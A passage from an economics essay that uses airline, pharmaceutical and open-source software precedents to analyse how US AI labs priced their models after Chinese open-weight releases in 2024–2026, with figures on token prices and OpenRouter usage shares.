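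A fall in demand across a whole city could have produced the same pattern, so they also compared neighbouring airports. In Chicago, Southwest flew from Midway but not from O'Hare. When it began flying from another city's airport, incumbents cut fares to that airport from Midway, where Southwest could easily add the route, but not from O'Hare.

The incumbents' reason for moving early is less clear. They may have hoped to keep Southwest out, or they may have accepted that it was coming and wanted to win travellers' loyalty first. Passenger numbers rose as fares fell, which fits the second explanation, but there was only weak evidence that airlines added seats, which would have been one way to prepare for competition. Goolsbee and Syverson call the evidence on motive mixed. The study also covers only one entrant, which had a long record of following through on entry, and incumbents may not have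 reacted to the threat of entry by other airlines.

Fares fell when Southwest threatened to enter and fell again after it arrived, so the threat alone had not brought them down to cost. This is evidence against the strictest version of contestable markets, in which the possibility of entry is enough to do that. But it supports the weaker claim that an incumbent will give up some profit before it loses any customers.

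Frontier labs know roughly when the next strong open-weight model is due, because the lag behind the frontier has been fairly steady. If they behave like the airlines, they will lower prices before that model appears, mainly for the kinds of work it is likely to do well. Comparing prices just before and just after a release would then miss much of the effect. O'Hare's fares did not fall, so the airline study gives no reason to expect a price cut for a premium model that no rival is close to matching. Hosts of open-weight models might benefit less than they expected, because the labs' cheaper models would already be competing with them on price.

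### Large drug buyers with and without alternatives

Galbraith expected large buyers to win lower prices from powerful suppliers. Ellison and Snyder (2010), in *Countervailing Power in Wholesale Pharmaceuticals*, tested whether size is enough, using wholesale prices for nearly all prescription antibiotics sold in the US between January 1992 and August 1996. They compared what chains of four or more drugstores paid with what independents paid for the same drug, in the same package, from the same manufacturer and in the same month, which rules out most other reasons for a price difference.

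Drugstores have little say over what doctors prescribe, so they must stock a patented drug or turn customers away, and even the largest chain must buy it from a monopolist. Chains paid 0.2% more than independents for patented antibiotics, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. After the patent expired and one company made a generic, chains paid 1.7% less than independents for the generic, though this estimate is marginally significant. When several companies made the generic, the chains' discount was again close to zero, perhaps because competition had already pushed everyone's price down to cost.

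Hospitals paid less than drugstores for antibiotics because they can control what their doctors prescribe. A hospital keeps a formulary, a list of approved drugs, and can leave a drug off it if the manufacturer charges too much. Hospitals paid about 7% less than drugstores for patented antibiotics and about 28% less for branded antibiotics that faced generics. Ellison and Snyder report 8% and 33% because they treat differences in logarithms as percentages. The hospitals' advantage does not seem to come from size, since the largest drugstore chain had thousands of outlets and the largest hospital chain had about 170 hospitals. The advantage was also nearly as large when only chains were compared.

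The drugstore comparison is stronger evidence than the hospital one. Hospitals also paid about 14% less for generics that several companies made. Drugstores could switch between those makers too, so hospitals must have had some other advantage. The data leave out secret rebates, which probably went more often to hospitals and would make their real discounts larger. Antibiotics also have unusually many substitutes, but Ellison and Snyder cite a British inquiry into groceries with a similar result. Large grocers got discounts on store-brand goods, which many factories can make, but no significant discount on suppliers' own brands.

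US drugstores later sued drug manufacturers for giving health plans better prices. Some manufacturers settled for $350 million and promised the same discounts to any retailer that could "affect market share". The promise cost them little, because a retailer that can shift sales from one drug to another gets a discount anyway.

This is the closest test of countervailing power, and it suggests that a frontier lab will discount for customers who can move work to another model, whatever their size. A medium-sized software company that already sends part of its work to an open-weight model might get a better price than a government department that places a larger order but has little leverage because it insists on one lab's model.

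The size of the hospitals' discounts may also be a guide. Hospitals got much smaller discounts on patented drugs that had only similar rivals than on branded drugs that had exact copies. An open-weight model is more like a competing drug for the same illness than a generic copy of the closed model. By that analogy, labs would give modest discounts on premium models to buyers who can switch, even when the open rival is good. Only hosts of the same open model sell exact copies, and their prices should be low for everyone, so a large customer would gain little by bargaining.

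### Free software against paid software

Linux, a free operating system, competed with Microsoft's Windows, and free databases such as MySQL competed with Oracle's. As with open weights, anyone could copy the product and run it on their own machines. Taboga says that the established vendors at first saw free software as a threat to their existence, because they reasoned that nobody would pay for what they could get free. Three decades later, both kinds of software coexist profitably.

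Taboga gives several reasons. Free software appealed most to organisations with their own engineers, which wanted to inspect and change the code or avoid per-user fees. Other customers wanted a finished system and someone to call when it failed. Vendors also added services such as security and managed databases, so customers were no longer comparing only the programs. Free web servers helped build the commercial internet, which created demand for the vendors' other products. Finally, vendors made free products part of their own businesses. Microsoft now supports Linux on its cloud service, and Oracle acquired the company that owned MySQL.

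Some firms lost a great deal because profits moved to other parts of the industry. Taboga adds that the comparison with AI is imperfect, since volunteers wrote much of the early free software, whereas companies have spent heavily to train open-weight models.

Taboga's history explains how vendors survived but has no figures on what they charged. Two episodes suggest that free rivals did push down the price of Windows, but only where customers had a real alternative. In 2003 the city of Munich was choosing software for about 14,000 computers. According to USA Today, Microsoft cut its offer by about 35%, to $23.7 million, but the city chose Linux even though it was more expensive. The city did switch, but it voted to return to Windows in 2017, so the change was expensive to sustain.

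The second episode concerned netbooks, small cheap laptops that makers began to sell with Linux in 2007. Microsoft offered those makers an older version of Windows, and Windows soon dominated netbooks. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2009 that Microsoft earned less than $15 per netbook, compared with an estimated $50 to $60 per ordinary computer. Microsoft had cut its price on machines where Linux was a threat and kept it elsewhere. Neither episode is a controlled study, and other pressures, such as the low price of netbooks themselves, also affected prices.

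*Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* (2006), by Ramon Casadesus-Masanell and Pankaj Ghemawat, uses a mathematical model to suggest why free software did not displace Windows. In the model, Microsoft maximises its profit and Linux is always free. Each system becomes more valuable as more people use it, because developers write more programs for it. Microsoft can therefore charge a low price now to keep its lead in users and earn more later. If Windows begins with more users and has no cost disadvantage, Linux never overtakes it, however quickly Linux improves with use. But Windows can lose the whole market if enough large buyers, such as governments, think ahead and choose Linux to build it up, and if improvement with use is fast enough.

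The database market seems to have divided in a similar way. After reviewing Oracle's purchase of Sun Microsystems, which owned MySQL, the European Commission concluded in January 2010 that Oracle and MySQL competed in some parts of the market but were not close rivals in others, such as the most demanding systems. A bank running its accounts on Oracle could not credibly threaten to switch to MySQL, so free databases probably did little to hold down prices for such systems.

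The software cases suggest that frontier labs would discount selectively, cutting prices most for the customers and products they could lose to rivals and keeping prices high where the closed model is hard to replace. Much of a lab's profit might move from tokens to the services around its model. The Linux and Windows case offers the labs only limited reassurance, because it depends on users making a system more valuable to other users. That effect may be weaker in AI, where customers can use a model without waiting for other companies to write programs for it.

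### How the cases compare

| Case | Closeness of the substitute | Limits on the rival's capacity | Could buyers switch? | What the incumbent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic drugs | Same active ingredient | Small for simple pills, larger for drugs that are hard to make | Many did, but a loyal group stayed | Often raised list prices; may have slowed increases in recent years |
| Southwest | Similar flight on the same route | Limited by aircraft, but it could add a route quickly | Easily, on the next trip | Cut fares before entry and again after |
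| Antibiotics | Exact copies or similar drugs | Many makers | Hospitals could, drugstores mostly could not | Discounted for hospitals, with little or nothing for large chains |
| Free software | Good for some work, weaker for the most demanding | Almost none, since copying was free | At high cost | Discounted where customers could leave |

How closely a rival's product matches the incumbent's is a poor guide to what the incumbent will charge. Many drug brands raised their prices when identical generics arrived, while airlines cut fares against a rival with a somewhat different service. Closeness is a better guide to how many customers leave.

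Production capacity affects prices mainly through the number of sellers. In the data of Aitken and colleagues, the blood pressure drug Cozaar had 14 makers a year after the first generic arrived, while Augmentin XR, an antibiotic that was harder to make and sold in small volumes, had two. Open-weight models fall between drugs and software in this respect, since copying them costs almost nothing but running them takes scarce chips. In the Plavix dispute, a court stopped Apotex within weeks, but the copies it had already shipped lasted until late 2007. Downloaded weights don't run out, but a shortage of chips could leave a large model with as few sellers as Augmentin XR had.

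In three of the four cases, customers' ability to switch is the best guide to how incumbents responded. Hospitals got discounts, Munich got an offer, and airline passengers could take a different flight next time. The exception is generic drugs, where many patients switched, leaving the brand with only loyal patients and less reason to cut its price. The ability to switch therefore protects customers who might leave, but it can make those who stay worse off.

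AI customers include both kinds. A company whose software can send each request to the cheapest model is like a hospital with a formulary. Someone who has used one chatbot for two years and doesn't look at prices is more like a loyal patient. A lab that can tell them apart has an incentive to charge them differently, through private contracts or by offering a cheaper model to the first group.

The airline and drug cases suggest opposite outcomes for the strongest closed models, but both could happen because a frontier model does not stay at the frontier for long. When an open-weight rival comes close to matching a lab's existing model, the lab may cut that model's price, as the airlines cut fares. It can then offer a newer model at the old price to customers who need the best, and keep its profit from them as the drug makers did. The price of the best model on sale might therefore stay the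 same even as the price of each individual model falls.

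## How US labs' prices moved after Chinese releases

US labs' prices in 2026 roughly followed that mixture of the airline and drug cases. In the four months after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, OpenAI cut the prices of its small and mid-range models, some of them steeply. Anthropic dropped a planned price rise in August and cut its most expensive tier's price by 20% in November. The cause of the cuts is less clear, because AI models were getting cheaper to run anyway and the US labs were also competing with one another.

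Below, a price such as K3's $3/$15 means $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written.

### DeepSeek-V2 and R1

When DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024 at $0.14 per million input tokens, OpenAI's prices were already falling. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) lists GPT-4 at $30 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo at $10 that November. GPT-4o followed at $5 in May 2024, about a week after V2. OpenAI must have developed GPT-4o before it saw V2, although it could still have changed the price. The smaller GPT-4o mini looks more like a response, since it came out in July 2024 at $0.15, one cent more than V2. But Google was also selling small, cheap models by then.

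DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 at $0.55/$2.19 per million input/output tokens, when OpenAI charged $15/$60 for o1, a reasoning model of similar ability. OpenAI responded by selling cheaper reasoning models instead of cutting the price of o1, which was still $15/$60 in a later list from ScriptByAI, a website that tracks AI prices. It released o3-mini at $1.10/$4.40 eleven days after R1, and in June 2025 it cut the input price of the stronger o3 from $10 to $2.

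R1 probably explains only part of this. OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December 2024, so R1 could at most have influenced its price. The cut to o3 came almost five months after R1, when Google and Anthropic were also selling reasoning models. Other US prices stayed the same or rose. Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 at $3/$15, the same price as its predecessor. Three days later, OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 at $75/$150, 30 times the price of GPT-4o per input token.

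Du nevertheless concludes from R1 that new entrants can quickly discipline premium prices. Du's evidence is that the ratio of reasoning-model prices to ordinary-model prices fell from 83 in the third quarter of 2024 to 0.51 in the first quarter of 2025. But the 0.51 is R1's price divided by the average price of ordinary models, and OpenAI was still charging $15 for o1. The next quarter's ratio uses o3's launch price instead and is back at 23. Buyers did gain a cheap alternative, but the ratio does not measure any price cut by OpenAI.

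### Price rises before Kimi K3

In the first half of 2026, prices fell in China and rose in the US. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April at $5/$30, roughly double GPT-5.4's price, according to Doolpa's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 With State-of-the-Art Agentic Coding* (2026). In late May, DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi cut their prices, Xiaomi by 99% on one model. By mid-June, Tencent, MiniMax and Alibaba had followed with cuts or promotions of 50 to 70%, as Jiang (2026) reported in *AI for less*.

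The US labs did not follow with price cuts. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June at $10/$50, twice the price of Claude Opus 4.8. In early July, OpenAI launched the three GPT-5.6 models and priced the strongest, Sol, the same as GPT-5.5. If low Chinese prices alone had been enough to restrain US labs, these models should have been cheaper. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, was nine points behind Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index, which may have been too far behind for Anthropic's best customers to consider switching.

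### The cuts after Kimi K3

The main US price changes since Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July 2026 are below.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Earlier price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5, replacing Opus 4.8 | $5/$25 | $5/$25 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1/$6 | $0.20/$1.20 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50/$15 | $2/$12 |
| 10 August | Claude Sonnet 5 | Planned rise to $3/$15 | Stays at $2/$10 |
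| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5/$30 | $4/$20 (promotion) |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol | $4/$20 | $2/$10 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna, replacing GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20/$1.20 | $0.10/$0.50 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2, replacing Fable 5.1 | $10/$50 | $8/$40 |

OpenAI's 80% price cut to Luna, its smallest model, was unusual in both size and timing. Closed labs rarely change a model's price after launch, and *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found only one such change in price data from April 2024 to November 2025. OpenAI cut the prices of Luna and the mid-range Terra about three weeks after launching them. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), it credited cheaper serving and did not mention any Chinese rival. It kept Sol's price unchanged until 21 August, when it introduced a promotion lasting until at least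 21 November, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026).

Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 in June at an introductory price of $2/$10 and planned to raise it to $3/$15 on 1 September. On 10 August it made the introductory price permanent, according to a correction to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5*, and gave no reason. Customers avoided a 50% increase, but the price they were already paying did not fall.

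Opus 5 cost the same as Opus 4.8, the model it replaced, though press reports often count it as a price cut because it cost half as much as Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists every Opus model from 4.5 to 5 at $5/$25 at the end of August. Opus customers got a better model for the same money, and customers saved if they had needed Fable 5 and could now manage with Opus 5. On CursorBench, a coding test, Opus 5 came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score at half the cost per task, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. For that kind of work, the price of a given quality halved within about six weeks, without Anthropic changing the price of any model.

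Prices at the top of the range are harder to compare because labs keep adding new tiers. In September, OpenAI's best model was GPT-6 Astra, listed at $10/$50, twice the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. But Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026) notes that ChatGPT subscribers get Astra under the name GPT-6 Pro, and OpenAI had charged $30/$180 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Astra is about two-thirds cheaper than that model. Anthropic's prices are similarly ambiguous. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8 but less than half as much as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations.

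Anthropic first cut the price of the Fable tier on 9 November, by 20%, five days after Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The cut also made Fable 5.2 cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. Google was discounting less visibly, through a Google Cloud price list that offers customers half their spending back as credits on some Gemini 4 models.

### Why token prices and the cost of a task differ

A customer wants a finished task, and its cost depends on how many tokens the model uses as well as on the price of each:

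*cost per task = tokens read × price per token read + tokens written × price per token written*

Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on every model, so its bills reflect both token prices and the number of tokens each model uses. Taboga reports that the tests cost $2,437 for K3 and $3,443 for GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 was therefore 29% cheaper to run, a smaller gap than the 40 to 50% difference in token prices. Output tokens made up roughly 80% of K3's bill. Artificial Analysis's per-task figures show a saving of only 10%.

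Running the tests on Grok 4.5, a model from the US company xAI, cost $640, about a quarter of the cost for K3 and slightly less than the $712 for GLM-5.2. Taboga describes both Grok and GLM as slightly weaker than K3, but a US company that wanted to save money in July 2026 did not have to choose a Chinese model. xAI was putting pressure on the same prices as the Chinese labs, which makes it harder to credit OpenAI's price cuts to Chinese competition.

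After its price cut, Luna cost almost as little per task as the cheapest Chinese models. It cost about $0.05 per task and scored above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to an OpenAI chart described in *OpenAI突然宣布：GPT-5.6大幅降价，2折起售* (江, 2026). DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $0.04 per task and scored about 44.

The cost of a task can also rise while token prices fall. Fable 5.2 has a 20% lower token price than Fable 5.1, but at its highest effort setting it costs roughly twice as much per task, according to CloudZero, which sells cost-tracking software for technology. That implies it uses about 2.5 times as many tokens. Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that business customers had already complained that Fable 5 used up their budgets.

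Customers' bills can also fall while headline prices stay the same. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the start of September, it kept the headline price at $10/$50 but cut the charge for rereading already processed text from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens. Suppose an AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, rereads 100,000 tokens at each step, reads 2,000 new ones and writes 1,000. Each step would cost 17 cents on Fable 5 and 9.5 cents on Fable 5.1, a saving of 44%.

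### Du's study of token prices

Du, of Wuhan University, has made the broadest attempt to measure the trend. The study combines the prices of 318 models on one day in March 2026, Epoch AI's database of AI models, and 62 launch prices from 2020 to 2026 that Du compiled by hand. Its results on price trends are based on the 62 launch prices, of which 22 are from OpenAI, 14 from Anthropic and five from DeepSeek.

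Du sorts models into three price tiers and fits a curve of steady percentage decline to each:

*P(t) = P₀e^(−λt)*

Here *P(t)* is the price per million input tokens after *t* years, *P₀* is the starting price and *λ* is the rate of decline. The half-life, the time a price takes to halve, is 0.693 divided by *λ*. For the cheapest models *λ* is 0.629, which gives a half-life of 1.10 years, compared with 1.55 years for mid-priced models and 3.59 years for flagships, the most expensive tier.

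The flagship half-life means very little, because Du had just 12 flagship prices and the curve accounts for only 3% of the variation in them. Even among the cheapest models it accounts for only 19%, so the date is a poor guide to any particular model's price.

Du's definition of a flagship, a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens, also makes flagship prices look steadier than they are. If a lab cuts the price of its best model from $10 to $4, that model moves into the middle tier, and the cut doesn't count as a fall in flagship prices. Du also applies the definition inconsistently, naming GPT-4 as a flagship but using its $30 price as the start of the decline in the middle tier.

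Du then uses a Chow test to find when the trend changed. The test checks whether separate trend lines before and after a given date fit the prices much better than a single line. Du tries each possible date and finds the biggest improvement at 1 May 2024, with a test statistic of 5.74. Du calls this the point where competition replaced technology as the main cause of falling prices.

The break is weaker evidence than it looks. Du reports odds of about 1 in 200 that chance would produce it, but that calculation assumes the researcher picked the date in advance. Trying many dates and keeping the best one makes a large test statistic more likely. The usual 5% threshold for such a search is about 5.9, so 5.74 falls just short. Only 16 prices come from before the break, and the mix of companies changed too. If DeepSeek's prices enter the data from V2 onwards, they pull the average down even if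 no US lab cut its prices.

Even if the break is real, its date is not enough to identify the cause, because OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 came out in the same month. A second, slightly weaker break falls in July 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o mini.

Du claims that each major open-source release "triggers measurable price reductions in closed-source competitors", but does not demonstrate it. The paper does not list the releases or compare closed models' prices before and after them, and the claim appears only in a discussion of competition policy. Du supports it by showing that open models offer more quality per dollar than closed ones, which makes pressure on the closed labs plausible but does not show that they cut prices in response.

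### How much of the decline is competition

Gundlach and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to estimate how much each cause contributed to the fall in prices. They recovered old prices from archived copies of the Artificial Analysis website, took the cheapest provider of each model, and multiplied its prices by the number of tokens the model had used on a test. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell. Their main results leave out any model if an earlier one scored higher and cost less.

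The cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. The cost of the best scores meanwhile rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the strongest models use so much more computing for each answer that this outweighs the fall in the price of computing.

Gundlach and colleagues compare price declines for closed and open-weight models to separate the effect of competition from that of better technology. Open-weight models should already sell for close to what they cost to run, so their prices should fall mostly because the technology improves. If closed models' prices fall faster, shrinking markups could explain the difference.

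On the science questions, the cost of a given score fell 4.6-fold a year among open-weight models and 5.3-fold among all models. Gundlach and colleagues use an outside estimate that the cost of computing on AI chips falls about 30% a year, a factor of 1.4. Dividing 4.6 by 1.4 leaves a factor of 3.2 for better algorithms, and dividing 5.3 by 4.6 leaves about 1.2 for everything else, including competition. For the mathematics problems, this last factor is 2.5.

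These estimates are very uncertain. For the science questions, the 90% range is 2.4 to 11.5 for all models and 2.2 to 9.6 for open ones, so the data are also consistent with competition having no effect. The method does not distinguish rivalry between OpenAI and Google from rivalry with DeepSeek, and the data end in November 2025, eight months before K3.

### What else could explain the 2026 cuts

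Besides Chinese competition, the most obvious explanation for US labs' falling prices is that models became cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen much faster, such as that of answering a question on a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy, which went from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a fall of more than 80-fold a year.

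Even a 13-fold annual decline in costs is too slow to explain the 80% cut to Luna's price. At that pace, costs would fall by about 14% in the three weeks between Luna's launch and its price cut, which is close to the 20% cut to Terra, but an 80% drop would take more than seven months. Epoch AI's estimate also measures what users pay for a given score, so it probably already includes some shrinking of markups.

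OpenAI's own figures support a similar conclusion. The company says GPT-5.6 Sol, working under human direction, rewrote software that helped cut Sol's serving cost by 20%. That saving could cover the whole price cut to Terra. If Luna's serving cost also fell by 20%, and its new price of $0.20 per million input tokens still covers that cost, then serving those tokens cost at most $0.25 when OpenAI charged $1, and at least three-quarters of the launch price was markup. Luna may have gained more from the new software than Sol did, but only a very large saving could account for an 80% price cut. OpenAI more likely gave up much of its markup.

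OpenAI may have had several reasons for cutting its prices. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) describes US labs fighting to keep customers who were switching to Chinese rivals. The headline of Liu's *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (2026) claims more than the article's evidence supports. The article compares prices and quotes a Los Angeles entrepreneur who finds GLM-5.2 as good as Claude for about 70% of daily work. That is good evidence that some customers had an alternative, but it doesn't show why OpenAI changed its prices.

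If a Chinese model prompted the cut in Luna's price, it was more likely GLM-5.2 than K3. Luna would have cost about $0.25 per task before the cut, far less than K3's $0.94. GLM-5.2 scored almost the same as Luna, and Taboga's figures suggest it cost roughly as much to use. The GPT-5.6 model closest to K3 was Sol. OpenAI left Sol's price unchanged for another three weeks, then cut it a month before replacing the model.

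US labs were also undercutting one another, and this began before K3. In June Anthropic paused a change that would have made some subscribers pay more, and The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* linked the decision to OpenAI. In July Google launched Gemini 3.6 Flash, which it said cost less per task than K3. 鞭牛士Bianews' *OpenAI大幅降低两款GPT-5.6模型价格* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report, lists Google, Microsoft and Chinese start-ups as the rivals OpenAI was trying to fend off. Anthropic dropped its Sonnet 5 price increase eleven days after OpenAI's cuts. The Stack's *Anthropic follows OpenAI with frontier model price cuts* treats this sequence as a possible sign of a price war.

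Customers had also become more careful with money. Many employers that had encouraged staff to use as much AI as they liked reined in spending when the bills arrived. In the dominant-firm model, this raises *e*, the responsiveness of total demand to price, which lowers the most profitable price even if rivals change nothing.

These causes also interact. If K3 led Google to price Gemini 3.6 Flash aggressively, and Google's price led OpenAI to cut Luna's price, then a Chinese release indirectly caused OpenAI's cut. I can't be more precise, because nobody outside the labs knows how they set these prices.

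### What a better study would need

A study that could separate these causes would need to track the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard, accounting for charges for reread text, promotional credits and the private discounts in large contracts. It would also need a measure of serving costs, which could be the price of an older open-weight model that many hosts still offer. Because the model does not change and the hosts compete, a fall in its price should mostly reflect cheaper computing.

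The study could then compare work that open models can do with work they cannot, much as Goolsbee and Syverson compared Chicago's two airports. Suppose that after a Chinese release, the price of routine coding falls by 50 percentage points and the price of very hard research questions falls by 20, with lower serving costs accounting for 15 points of each fall. Only US rivals can match the strongest model on the research questions, so competition among US labs accounts for the remaining 5 points there. If it also accounts for 5 points of the fall in coding prices, open models account for the other 30.

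That last step is the weak one, because US labs may compete harder over routine coding than over difficult research. Looking only at routine work would not help, because another US lab can nearly always do what an open model can.

Comparing prices before and after each release would be less reliable, because labs can see most Chinese releases coming. July 2026 would be especially hard to use for such a test, because Moonshot announced K3, Google and Anthropic launched new models, and Moonshot released K3's weights, all before OpenAI cut prices on 30 July. A reliable estimate would need dozens of releases, and only a few so far have come close to the frontier.

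Customers who are unlikely to use a Chinese model, such as US government agencies, would make a useful comparison group. On Anthropic's rate card, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 each cost 20% more on Amazon's government cloud than the standard price. Agencies therefore got the same percentage price cut with Sonnet 5 as everyone else, although few of them could have threatened to switch to GLM-5.2. Falling costs or rivalry among US labs would produce that result, but so would a lab responding to Chinese competition and applying one fixed surcharge to every list price. The discounts that agencies and private companies negotiate would be more revealing, but the labs don't publish them.

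## Why many buyers still pay more for closed models

Customers' purchases, unlike list prices, show how easily they could switch to another supplier. In 2025 a software company could get an open-weight model with similar test scores for about a tenth of the price of a closed one, yet closed models still handled most of the tokens that researchers could count. By mid-2026 their share had fallen sharply on OpenRouter, the marketplace behind most of the public evidence, though probably much less in the market as a whole.

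### The price gap in 2025

OpenRouter sells software developers access to hundreds of models through a single connection. It passes each request to the model's developer or to a host, adds a fee of about 5.5%, and publishes how many tokens each model handles. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) matched these token counts with each model's score on the Artificial Analysis index. They also had records of how much each corporate customer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, used each model between July 2023 and June 2025.

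Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis compared the prices of 152 models and found that an open model cost about 87% less per token than a closed one, after allowing for score, age, developer, ability to reason and the amount of text a model can read at once. They rounded this to 90% in the version published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026. Because the comparison is per token, it exaggerates the saving whenever the open model needs more tokens to do the same work.

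In three studies of OpenRouter traffic, open models still had a minority of the tokens. Demirer and colleagues put the open share at about 25% in January 2025, 45% in August and 25% again in December, after many developers adopted a cheap closed coding model from xAI. The August figure conflicts with the paper's introduction, which puts the share consistently below 30%. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found an average of 21% between May and September. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, had access to OpenRouter's internal records and put the share at about a third late in the year. The studies may differ in how they treat free usage and which models they count as open.

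### What the price elasticity measures

Demirer and colleagues also estimated how strongly buyers react to prices. Their preferred elasticity is 1.11, so a host that raises its price by 10% loses about 10% of its token sales. They compared hosts selling the same open model on the same day, adjusting for each host's usual popularity and for differences in speed. Closed models could not contribute to the estimate, because the few companies authorised to sell one nearly always charge the same price.

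The estimate therefore measures how customers move between hosts of one open model. The frontier labs' market power depends on how many customers would leave Claude for DeepSeek if Claude became more expensive, and the estimate doesn't measure that or the elasticity of the whole market. A host that cuts its price takes customers from other hosts, but when every seller cuts prices together, total use grows only if people find more work for AI to do. Demirer and colleagues expect that response to be considerably weaker. If the market-wide elasticity were 0.5, a 10% cut by every seller would raise token use by about 5% and reduce total spending by about 5%. A lab that expects its rivals to match a price cut would then have good reason to avoid one.

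Even as a measure of rivalry among hosts, 1.11 looks low. A seller whose customers react that weakly would do best with a markup of about 90% of its price (1 divided by 1.11), which is hard to believe when ten other hosts sell the same weights. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 0.7 to 1.5. It also relies on day-to-day price changes, and customers may take longer to respond. But OpenRouter's software steers many requests towards cheaper hosts, so some of the measured reaction comes from the software and not from customers.

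Hosts of the same open model charge different prices, and the faster ones tend to charge more. Some customers evidently pay extra for better service even when the weights are identical.

### How usage moved in 2026

Taboga estimated weekly usage on OpenRouter from the platform's data. The four US labs in the table are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and the figures exclude these labs' open models.

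| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four US labs (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four labs' share of traffic fell from 62% to 23% in six months, even though their token sales nearly tripled, because total traffic grew almost eightfold and they won only about 17% of the growth. They may also have lost some existing customers, but the totals don't show whether they did.

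Chinese models took much of the rest. They handled a record 58% or so of the tokens that US companies bought through OpenRouter, about three times their share in mid-January, according to a chart published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (*接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*). In the week to 22 November, they handled about 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens, or 53%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Growth rates in the same article imply a share of about 61% a week earlier. This eight-point drop suggests that many of these customers have little attachment to any one model.

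AI agents may explain some of the shift. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), agents sent 79% of the tokens on OpenRouter in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025. Because agents reread their earlier work at every step, a task that once took thousands of tokens can take millions. At that volume, a price difference that a developer once ignored becomes a large part of the bill.

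### Why OpenRouter exaggerates the change

OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the market, by Nagle and Yue's estimate. Microsoft's Azure service processed about 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, roughly as many as OpenRouter processed in the whole year. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they chose a service designed to make switching easy. Many are young companies building apps, and programming accounted for almost half of recent usage in Demirer and colleagues' data. Large companies often sign contracts directly with a lab or buy through a cloud provider, and the figures don't include people who pay for ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions.

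OpenRouter's data also leave out companies that run open models on their own servers, so the bias runs in both directions. Nagle and Yue think OpenRouter probably overstates the use of open models among the customers they can see.

In Nagle and Yue's data, open models had 21% of the tokens but 4% of the revenue. In the week of 14 September 2025, Anthropic took in about $2.7 million through OpenRouter, while DeepSeek, the highest-earning open developer, took in about $76,000.

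If closed models have a fraction *s* of the tokens and cost *k* times as much per token as the rest, their share of spending is

*sk / (sk + 1 − s)*

In the summer of 2025 the average closed token cost $1.86 per million and the average open token $0.23, a ratio (*k*) of about 8. If that ratio had held in 2026, the four labs' share of spending on OpenRouter would have fallen from 93% in January to 71% in July. With a ratio of 4, the July share would be 54%, and it would drop below half only if the labs' tokens cost less than about 3.3 times as much as the others. The US price cuts and the higher price of Kimi K3 lowered the ratio after July. The calculation is rough because the remaining traffic includes some closed models, but it shows that the labs could lose three-quarters of all tokens to other models and still collect most of the money.

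### How much buyers could have saved

Nagle and Yue tried to estimate the value of whatever keeps customers with closed models. For each closed model on OpenRouter in each week of summer 2025, they looked for an open model that scored higher on a benchmark and cost less. Qwen 235B, for example, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions (75% to 67%) and on a coding test (52% to 46%). GPT-4.1 had far more users, even though it cost $2.00 per million tokens and Qwen cost $0.18.

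They then calculated that moving all usage of such closed models to the better open ones would have cut total spending on the platform by 57 to 80%, depending on the benchmark and on how they chose the replacement, with a median of about 71%. At the median rate, buyers in a market estimated at $35.1 billion in 2025 would have saved $24.8 billion a year. Other estimates of the market's size and the savings rate put the figure between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

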